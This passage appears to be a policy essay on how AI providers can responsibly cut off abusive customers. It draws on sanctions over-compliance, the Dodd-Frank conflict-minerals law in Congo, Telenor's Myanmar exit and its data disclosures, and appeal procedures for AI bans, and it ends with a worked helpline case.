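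Over-compliance is common because it is often cheaper than checking. Suppose a provider makes $20 a year from an account, and breaking the sanctions would cost it $250,000 in fines and legal fees. If the chance that serving the account breaks the law is more than 1 in 12,500, the provider can expect to lose money by keeping it. Paying an employee to spend an hour checking would also cost more than $20. The provider will therefore be tempted to close every account that looks suspicious.

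Ordinary people have lost technology services this way. In December 2018, the workplace messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people whose internet addresses linked them to Iran and other sanctioned places. Some lived in Canada or the United States and had merely used Slack while travelling. Slack apologised and admitted it had closed accounts it shouldn't have.

Aid groups are especially exposed because they work in places under sanctions. Sanctions often exempt humanitarian work, but an exemption allows a provider to serve an aid group without requiring it to. Losing the service may severely harm a small group that uses it to find out who needs food or medicine, and the people whose help arrives late will probably never learn why.

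A provider acting on human rights grounds can make the same mistake. If it finds three abusive police forces in one country, banning every customer there takes less work than investigating each customer. Ownership bans, such as Anthropic's, also exclude firms that have done nothing wrong. The June order shows that the technology can make this worse, since a rule about foreign nationals ended up cutting Americans off from the models too.

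### Lost income and infant deaths in Congo

Children in eastern Congo may have died because companies broadly avoided the region's minerals. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law of July 2010, was meant to stop the trade in certain minerals from financing armed groups. It covers gold and three metals used in electronics: tin, tantalum and tungsten. Companies that use these minerals must investigate their origin and report whether purchases from the conflict zone may have benefited armed groups.

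The law didn't prohibit buying the three metals from the zone, but many American companies stopped buying them from anywhere in it because that was simpler than working out which mines were funding militias. Armed groups controlled or regularly visited only about half of the region's mines. In September 2010, Congo's government also banned small-scale mining in three provinces for six months, probably in response to the American law. Just after the ban ended, a coalition of large electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals hadn't funded the conflict.

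About 785,000 people in the region had worked as small-scale miners, digging with simple tools. Seay (2012), in *What's Wrong with Dodd-Frank 1502?*, put the number who lost their work between tens of thousands and 2 million. The upper figure is more than twice the estimated number of miners, so nobody seems to have had a reliable count.

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, used infant deaths to examine what happened to miners' communities. Their data came from a 2013 and 2014 survey in which mothers gave the dates of their children's births and any deaths, and covered 7,697 births in eastern Congo between 2007 and 2012. The villages most affected by the law were inside the conflict zone and within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine. Before the law, about 60 of every 1,000 babies there died before their first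 birthday.

The researchers compared the change in these villages with the change in two other groups of villages.

| Comparison villages | Estimated extra deaths per 1,000 births in the affected villages |
|---|---|
| Near the same kinds of mine, but outside the zone | 86 |
| Inside the zone, but further from such mines | 26 |

The first comparison produced the study's main finding, that the law raised infant deaths from 60 to 146 per 1,000. The two estimates differ so much because deaths fell near mines outside the zone, where high mineral prices probably helped families. The larger estimate therefore includes babies who would have lived if the affected villages had shared in the boom. The smaller estimate, still a 43% increase, measures how much worse these villages did than others in the zone that were further from the mines.

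The law formally covered gold, but buyers didn't boycott it, partly because smugglers already handled nearly all of it. Infant deaths didn't rise near gold mines, which suggests that the boycott, rather than something else happening in mining areas, caused the rise near other mines. Deaths did rise near mines that armed groups had never controlled. Parker and colleagues also found some evidence that mothers could afford less health care, such as bed nets that protect babies from malaria.

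The estimate is somewhat uncertain. The result stayed statistically significant in four of six versions of the analysis under a stricter test, which allowed for the fact that the same events could affect villages in the same territory. The study also relies on mothers' memories, and it counts the American law, Congo's ban and the electronics companies' boycott as one event.

Koch and Kinsbergen (2018), in *Exaggerating unintended effects?*, argue that people have exaggerated the damage. Callaway (2018) reports in *Study Finds Reliance on Outdated Data Leads to Exaggeration of Negative Impacts* that they object to how critics of the law used the study's data, which ends in 2012. Critics were still using it years later as if the boycott had continued. By 2016, exports of tin and tantalum from one of the main mining provinces had reached a record. They also point out that Congo's ban came before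 American regulators had finished writing the rules. Callaway, whose organisation defends the law, accepts that the ban and the companies' withdrawal together did serious harm to some mining communities.

This is a fair objection to claims that the harm was still going on in 2016. It weakens the original finding much less, because the babies had already died when exports recovered.

The withdrawal doesn't seem to have reduced violence either. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, followed the region until 2022. They found that fighting spread across territories with gold mines, probably because gold is easy to carry and hard to trace, and that the law had no effect on violence in territories with the other minerals. An earlier study found that violence fell in those territories, but it measured the change from 2014, four years after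 buyers began to pull out.

AI providers mostly sell to their customers rather than buying from them, so a cut-off is unlikely to take away a whole region's income. But people can still lose their income when a company loses its software. If a delivery firm assigns jobs with a model, its drivers may earn nothing until the firm finds another model. Two weeks without pay may leave a driver unable to buy food or pay the rent, though a software engineer could live on savings for that long. If the drivers are not employees, the firm might leave them out when it tells the provider how many jobs are at risk.

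### Data in worse hands

A company that leaves may also hand its customers' data to someone more dangerous. Telenor, a phone company mostly owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. The new military government pressed Telenor to switch on equipment for intercepting calls and messages in real time. Telenor refused because this would have breached sanctions and put customers in serious danger. It decided it had to leave.

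Telenor considered giving back its licence, shutting down the network, or selling the business. It chose to sell to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. The sale kept customers connected and staff employed, but it also gave M1 the customer data and the interception equipment, which Telenor had already installed, tested and made ready for use.

The sale became more dangerous before it was completed. By November 2021, Telenor knew that the junta would probably require a local majority owner, and that the owner would likely be a company with close ties to the junta. The sale went through on those terms in March 2022.

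SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to Norway's government-backed complaints office in July 2021 on behalf of 474 civil society groups from Myanmar, which stayed anonymous for their safety. They argued that Telenor hadn't properly assessed the danger to its customers, consulted the people affected or been open about its decision. In mediation, Telenor agreed to pay for a study of digital risks in Myanmar and to explore setting up a fund for people in danger. The talks ended in 2024 without a full agreement. The groups had asked for $180 million, or $10 for each former customer, while Telenor thought the fund should be used only to teach people about digital risks.

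The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025) found that Telenor's due diligence had fallen short of the OECD's standards:

- Telenor had no exit plan before the coup, even though the army had never fully given up power.
- It always put its employees' safety first, without weighing this against the danger to customers in particular cases.
- It didn't properly reassess the sale when it learned that the junta wanted a local owner.
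- Its contract didn't require M1 to adopt any human rights policies.

The office expects Telenor to help provide a remedy, mainly through the proposed fund, but it can't order compensation. It didn't decide whether Telenor's data had led to harm in any individual case.

Telenor (2025) disagreed with several findings. It said an employer can't give instructions that put its employees' lives at direct risk, and that the office had overlooked important facts that were too sensitive to share. It also noted that planning an exit before entering a country became a formal part of international standards only in 2022 or 2023.

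Telenor told the complaints office that employees who deleted customer data could have faced execution without trial. That is a good point, but it doesn't explain why Telenor did so little for customers before the coup, when it could have stored less data or taught people how to protect themselves, neither of which would have risked anyone's life.

Staying also caused some of the harm. After the coup, Telenor met all of the junta's requests for customers' past records, and Norway's public broadcaster reported that these covered about 1,300 people. In April 2026, a Swedish organisation filed a class action in Norway over these disclosures rather than the sale of the business. It seeks €9,000 for each customer, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Telenor lawsuit re sharing customers data with Myanmars military government*, which lists the case as ongoing. SOMO's *Myanmar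 customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military* reports that at least 1,253 phone numbers are known to be affected, which would make the claim worth at least €11 million if each belongs to a different person. Telenor considers the claim unlikely to succeed, according to DVB's *Telenor faces lawsuit over claims it exposed Myanmar customers’ data*.

One of the plaintiffs, the human rights defender Ko Ye, had asked Telenor to delete his data because he feared that the junta would get it. Telenor refused, according to SOMO's *The Telenor Myanmar scandal*. Another plaintiff is the widow of an opposition politician whom the junta executed after Telenor shared his call log and location. Most customers didn't know what data Telenor held about them, so they had even less chance of being heard. The complaints office found no sign that Telenor had consulted people at risk in Myanmar,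 although the company held at least 125 calls and meetings about human rights there in 2021.

An AI provider could face this problem if it sold a regional business or passed customers' stored conversations to a successor. Those conversations may reveal more than a log of whom an activist called, such as what she was planning and where she meant to hide. The disclosure cannot be undone once a government has read them.

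### Are these harms an excuse for keeping the revenue?

A provider that wants to keep a profitable customer has a reason to emphasize the harm that patients and drivers would suffer if it left. Many companies that stayed in Russia made similar claims. B4Ukraine found that six of the 20 companies with the highest revenue there in 2022 said they supplied essential goods. Mondelez, which makes sweets and biscuits, used this argument while its Russian profits rose sharply.

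Even a company that stays in Russia for its employees' sake could put them in danger, because Russian law requires employers to help deliver military call-up papers. An employee of Raiffeisen, an Austrian bank, died in the war even though the bank had requested an exemption for him.

Some of the harms are still real, and a provider shouldn't ignore them just because a self-interested company might cite them too. Principle 19 calls for "credible assessments", so the provider must support its claims with evidence. It should find out how many people depend on the service, what they would use instead and how long switching would take. It should also ask some of these people directly, because the customer has its own reasons to exaggerate.

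The assessment should cover what the provider plans to do. Telenor gave the Norwegian complaints office a human rights assessment of abandoning the business and of letting it go bankrupt, but not of selling it. The provider should also revisit the assessment when the facts change. Telenor had defended the sale partly by saying it would preserve a phone company independent of the junta. That was no longer true once a local company with ties to the junta became the majority owner.

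The harm from staying needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the provider in the opening example finds that 150 of the 200 clinics can take bookings by phone, while the other 50 also use the service to translate consultations and need two weeks to test a replacement. That is a good reason to keep serving those 50 clinics for two weeks, but it doesn't justify helping the police track protesters in the meantime.

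## How can a provider withdraw service responsibly?

A provider can be right to cut off a customer and still do it badly. It might leave patients without a helpline, give an abuser a month to copy its files, or reveal who complained. Several organisations have published advice on leaving a business relationship well, but mostly for other kinds of business:

- The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights devoted two paragraphs of its 2020 report to companies pulling out of a conflict zone.
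- The Ethical Trading Initiative, a British alliance of companies, trade unions and charities, wrote for companies that stop buying from a supplier. The Ethical Trading Initiative's *ETI Technical Guidance on Responsible Disengagement* (2026) is the most detailed of the four.
- Eighteen campaign groups, including Anti-Slavery International and SOMO, set out their demands for the EU's due diligence directive in *Civil Society Organisations' recommendations on responsible disengagement* (2023).
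- The UN Environment Programme's partnership with banks, insurers and investors wrote for financial firms that drop a client or sell a stake. Its checklist is the UNEP Finance Initiative's *Responsible exit considerations*.

All four want a company to find out whom its departure will hurt, talk to those people and reduce the harm. They differ more on speed and openness. The Ethical Trading Initiative treats leaving as a last resort, while the campaign groups make an exception for gross and systemic abuse by a state, when they think a company should leave swiftly. The campaign groups also want companies to publish their exit strategies. An AI provider could publish its general procedure, but publishing the plan for a particular customer in advance would help an abusive customer decide what to copy before losing access.

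### What carries over to a seller of AI access

| Advice to buyers and investors | How it applies to an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Plan early, consult people and explain the decision in writing | Applies, with exceptions where a warning would be dangerous |
| Reduce orders gradually | Applies only to harmless uses, because phasing out an abusive use prolongs the abuse |
| Give the supplier time to find other buyers | Becomes time for end users to find another service |
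| Make sure workers get their wages and severance pay | Rarely applies, though the provider can refund prepaid fees |
| Check the human rights record of whoever buys the stake | Applies if the provider sells part of its business or recommends a replacement |
| Keep monitoring after leaving | Applies, but the provider no longer has usage data and has to ask people |

When a clothing company leaves an abusive factory, the abused workers may also lose their jobs. But when an AI customer abuses a service, the people it harms, such as protesters, are often not the people who depend on the service, such as patients. A slow exit protects the patients but leaves the protesters exposed to the abuse for longer. The provider therefore needs two timetables, a fast one for ending the abusive use and a slower one for everything else.

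A provider should also cut off no more service than necessary. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Policies and Enforcement* (2025), which is about generative AI, recommends that penalties be necessary, proportionate to the violation and the same for every type of customer and region. For example, a provider that suspends a small firm for selling patient data should also suspend a large one that does the same.

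### Agree on the exit before signing

The Working Group expects the need to leave a conflict zone to develop gradually, giving a company time to plan. An AI provider may get no such warning, since one email can reveal an abuse that has been going on for months. The provider should therefore have an exit plan before the customer starts using its service.

The Ethical Trading Initiative reprints a model contract clause by the Responsible Contracting Project. It requires whichever side ends the contract to consider the harm to people, work with the other side to reduce it, and give reasonable notice. These duties apply even after an event outside both sides' control. An AI provider could use most of the clause, but it would need an exception for cases where working with the customer would aid abuse.

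Current AI contracts deal more with the two companies than with the people who rely on the service. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* (2026), Anthropic must give a customer 30 days' notice if it ends the contract without a particular reason, and 30 days to fix a serious breach. It can stop immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. Another clause, quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), excludes liability for anything a customer loses in a suspension, including data. These clauses may give a patient who depends on that customer some time, but they offer no other protection.

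If people depend on a customer's service, the contract should also settle:

- separate access keys for each function, so that the provider can switch off one without the others
- a named backup service, and how long it takes to switch to it
- who owns the end users' records
- the provider's right to warn end users directly
- the grounds on which the provider can suspend without notice

The right to warn people directly matters because the customer may not tell them. Trade unions told the Ethical Trading Initiative that suppliers are sometimes slow to tell workers about a buyer's exit because they fear the workers will leave. The Initiative recommends getting written confirmation from the supplier and checking with the unions. A helpline company could similarly hide a suspension from its clinics for fear of losing them.

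### Consult people without tipping off the abuser

The campaign groups want the law to require consultation before a company leaves. The Ethical Trading Initiative would let the amount of consultation depend on the risk. If a small buyer leaves a supplier with plenty of other customers, talking to the supplier and the buyer's own staff may be enough. An exit that could put a whole district out of work calls for talks with workers and local groups.

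It also found that commercial managers often make the decision and bring in human rights staff later, sometimes after the exit. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake. The team that bans accounts may see only a suspicious pattern of requests, while a salesperson knows that the customer uses the account to answer calls from patients. Both the team and the salesperson should have a say before a planned cut-off.

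When the provider can't ask the affected people without alerting the customer, it can consult independent experts instead. For example, it could ask a doctor and a patients' association what would happen if a clinic helpline stopped for a day, without naming the helpline. Asking before signing the contract would be better still, because there would be no planned withdrawal to reveal.

The provider should also be careful when it explains its withdrawal in public, because under Principle 21 (reproduced by Shift), a company's statements shouldn't endanger affected people or its own staff.

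### When should notice give way to speed?

In an ordinary exit, the provider should give the customer written reasons, a record of earlier attempts to solve the problem, and a timetable. The Ethical Trading Initiative doesn't set a standard notice period. A buyer should consider how much of the supplier's output it takes and how long the supplier's workers need to find other income. For fresh produce, the period should follow the harvest. For an AI provider, the closest equivalent is the time end users need to move to a tested replacement.

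There are three good reasons to suspend the abusive use without notice:

- **The abuse would continue or get worse.** A customer that knows it has 30 days left may use them to collect as much as it can.
- **Evidence would disappear.** The customer could delete its logs or move its files to another company.
- **Someone could suffer retaliation.** A customer with a month's warning has time to look for the employee who talked.

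Principle 24, which puts the most severe and hardest-to-repair harms first, supports acting quickly. The UNEP Finance Initiative likewise recommends tighter deadlines for severe or continuing harm.

Even if a provider acts quickly, the reasons it gives for withdrawing service can expose an informant. If only three employees had seen a document, quoting it narrows the search to them. The provider should base its explanation on its own usage logs where it can, and show any other evidence to an independent reviewer. It shouldn't give a false reason, because that would make a fair appeal impossible.

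After an immediate suspension, the provider still owes the customer the safeguards it skipped. Within the hour, it should tell the customer which function is off and name a person to call. Within a day, it should explain the suspension as fully as is safe. Within a few days, someone who took no part in the decision and can restore the service should hear the customer's side. The provider must also carry out the consultation it postponed, then set a date for deciding whether to lift the suspension, narrow it or end the relationship.

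A case from April 2026 shows what happens without these steps. Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than 60 accounts, with an email that didn't explain which rule Belo was accused of breaking. The only way to appeal was a Google Form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo's chief executive complained publicly, and the company regained access after 15 hours. The ban was apparently a false positive. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the form or the publicity led to the correction, and a small clinic might not have been able to attract publicity.

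### Move the people and the records

The Working Group suggests that a company leaving a conflict zone hand any side services it provides, such as a charity programme, to a suitable organisation. A provider could similarly help a hospital or charity take over a customer's harmless service. The provider should check the new operator first, and the UNEP Finance Initiative's tests for buyers are a useful start. They include a good track record, relevant experience and a plausible plan for meeting human rights requirements.

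Records need more care, because some belong to the people who depend on the service and some may be the product of abuse. A provider shouldn't help a customer export a list of dissidents, but patients need their appointment histories. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned individual subscribers can still log in and export their data, although the company may restrict what they can take depending on the violation. Business customers need a similar policy.

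Anthropic also lets banned users delete their accounts. In a human rights case, the provider should save the evidence before deleting an account, if the law allows. It should keep only what a court or the victims are likely to need and limit who can access it. It should then delete everything else by a fixed date, including any custom model trained on the victims' data, and confirm the deletion in writing.

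### Do current appeals pass the tests?

Principle 31 sets eight criteria for complaints processes outside the courts. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 31* reproduces them with the official commentary. Every such process should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of learning. A process that a company helps run should also be based on dialogue with the people it is for.

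The commentary adds that a company can't legitimately be the sole judge of a complaint against it. If the two sides can't agree, an independent third party should decide. BSR wants appeals against AI companies' enforcement decisions to meet most of these tests too.

Anthropic's published procedure does only part of this:

| Test | What Anthropic offers | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Its own Safeguards team reviews the appeal | Not for serious disputes, which need an outside reviewer |
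| Accessible | A form for banned users, and a review button for members of an organisation on hold | Partly, since people without an account can't use either |
| Predictable | No deadlines, and a warning that replies are slower than usual | No |
| Equitable | Belo received no details of the alleged violation | Not in that case |
| Transparent | Total numbers of bans, appeals and reversals | Partly |

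The other three tests are harder to judge from outside because Anthropic doesn't explain what it learned from its mistakes, how it weighs the rights of people who depend on a banned customer, or whether it consulted users about the procedure.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. More than one appeal in ten therefore succeeded, which would be serious if one of them came from a hospital. The figures don't show how often bans are wrong, because only about 3% of banned users appealed and many of the rest were probably spammers. Anthropic doesn't separate business customers from individuals or report how long appeals took.

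There is less evidence about OpenAI. In its business terms, OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice before a suspension. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that the message deactivating their organisation's account had no appeal link or form. A single unverified complaint can't show how OpenAI usually treats its customers.

Outside pressure for better appeals has mostly focused on consumers. Anthropic's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover only certain features of Claude.ai, its consumer website. Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* would have companies offer appeals and publish enforcement data, but only for consumer services.

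A provider could fix much of this cheaply. It could promise a reply from a person within 24 hours when health or safety is at stake, and send disputes with large customers to an independent panel. It also needs a separate complaints channel for people who aren't customers, in their own languages and with protection against reprisals. An activist whom a customer is tracking, for example, should be able to complain without opening an account.

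### Remedy and return

If a provider contributed to the harm, Principle 22 still requires it to help provide a remedy after it withdraws service. The campaign groups wanted EU law to state clearly that withdrawing doesn't end this duty.

The Ethical Trading Initiative applies the same rule to harm from the exit itself. A provider that was only linked to a customer's abuse could still owe something to patients if it shut down their helpline carelessly. If there may have been a crime, the provider will usually also have to cooperate with the courts.

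The Ethical Trading Initiative suggests monitoring the effects of leaving for about six months and keeping complaint channels open. It also wants companies to explain the conditions for resuming business and to review the decision periodically. Before restoring service to a customer, an AI provider could reasonably require that the abuse has stopped, an outsider has confirmed this, the victims are getting a remedy and nobody has punished the informants. A customer that deliberately organised the abuse may also need new management.

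### A clinic helpline that sells patient data

Suppose a firm runs a helpline for 60 clinics. About 1,200 patients use it each day, and 40 of them need urgent care. The firm also has a tool that pulls names, addresses and injuries from the transcripts. The firm told its AI provider that the tool was for billing, and the provider's engineers helped build it. In fact, the firm sells about 200 patients' records a day to a security service that is looking for injured protesters.

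On 18 January 2027, an automatic alert shows the tool sending records to the security service, but nobody at the provider follows it up. On Monday 1 March, a nurse who works for the firm sends the provider a copy of the sales contract, which matches the provider's logs.

The provider has contributed to the harm since at least the time it ignored the alert. The firm has sold about 8,400 records in those 42 days. Giving the firm 30 days' notice would allow it to sell another 6,000, so the provider should act immediately.

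| Deadline | What stops | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| First hour, 1 March | The extraction tool, its access keys and bulk downloads | Saves the logs, keeps the helpline running, and tells the firm which tool is off and whom to call |
| First week, by 8 March | The firm's handling of urgent calls | Explains its reasons, hears the firm, consults doctors and patient groups, and helps the clinics send urgent calls to a hospital |
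| First 90 days, by 30 May | The rest of the helpline and the firm's account | Helps the clinics move routine calls and records, deletes what nobody needs as evidence, and starts providing a remedy |

The helpline is the hardest part because the firm keeps collecting information while running it, and could sell that information even without the tool, but closing the helpline for a week could leave 280 urgent patients without help. In the first hour, the provider should therefore set the model not to ask for names or addresses unless someone needs an ambulance. The firm can still see phone numbers, so this is tolerable for only a few days.

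The firm might also shut down the helpline to pressure the provider, so the hospital's line has to be ready on the first day. This is realistic only if the contract named that line as the backup.

On 2 March, the provider sends its written reasons. It cites the logs but not the sales contract, which few people apart from the nurse could have copied. On 3 March, a reviewer who took no part in the suspension hears the firm. If the records turn out to have gone to a health insurer for billing, the provider should restore the tool that day, apologise and correct anything it has told the clinics. If the firm blames a rogue manager, the tool stays off while an outsider checks that claim.

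If the reviewer confirms the sales, the clinics redirect urgent calls by 5 March and routine calls by 31 March, when the provider closes the firm's account. The patients' records go to the clinics, provided the contract gave the clinics ownership of them.

The provider then has to reach the people whose records the firm sold after the alert. A text message could be dangerous if the security service is monitoring their phones, so doctors the patients trust should tell them in person where possible. By 30 April, the provider should set up a fund for lawyers, safe housing and medical care elsewhere, and have an independent body decide the claims. It should also look into sales before 18 January, since its engineers built the tool and may have missed earlier signs. The firm owes these patients a remedy too, but they shouldn't have to wait for it to pay.

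On 30 May, the provider publishes how many people it has reached and helped, without details that could identify them. It keeps the complaints channel open until the end of September, six months after the account closed. If the new helpline answers only 1,000 patients a day, the provider should ask the clinics what happened to the other 200. Some may have stopped seeking treatment because they no longer trust any helpline with their names.
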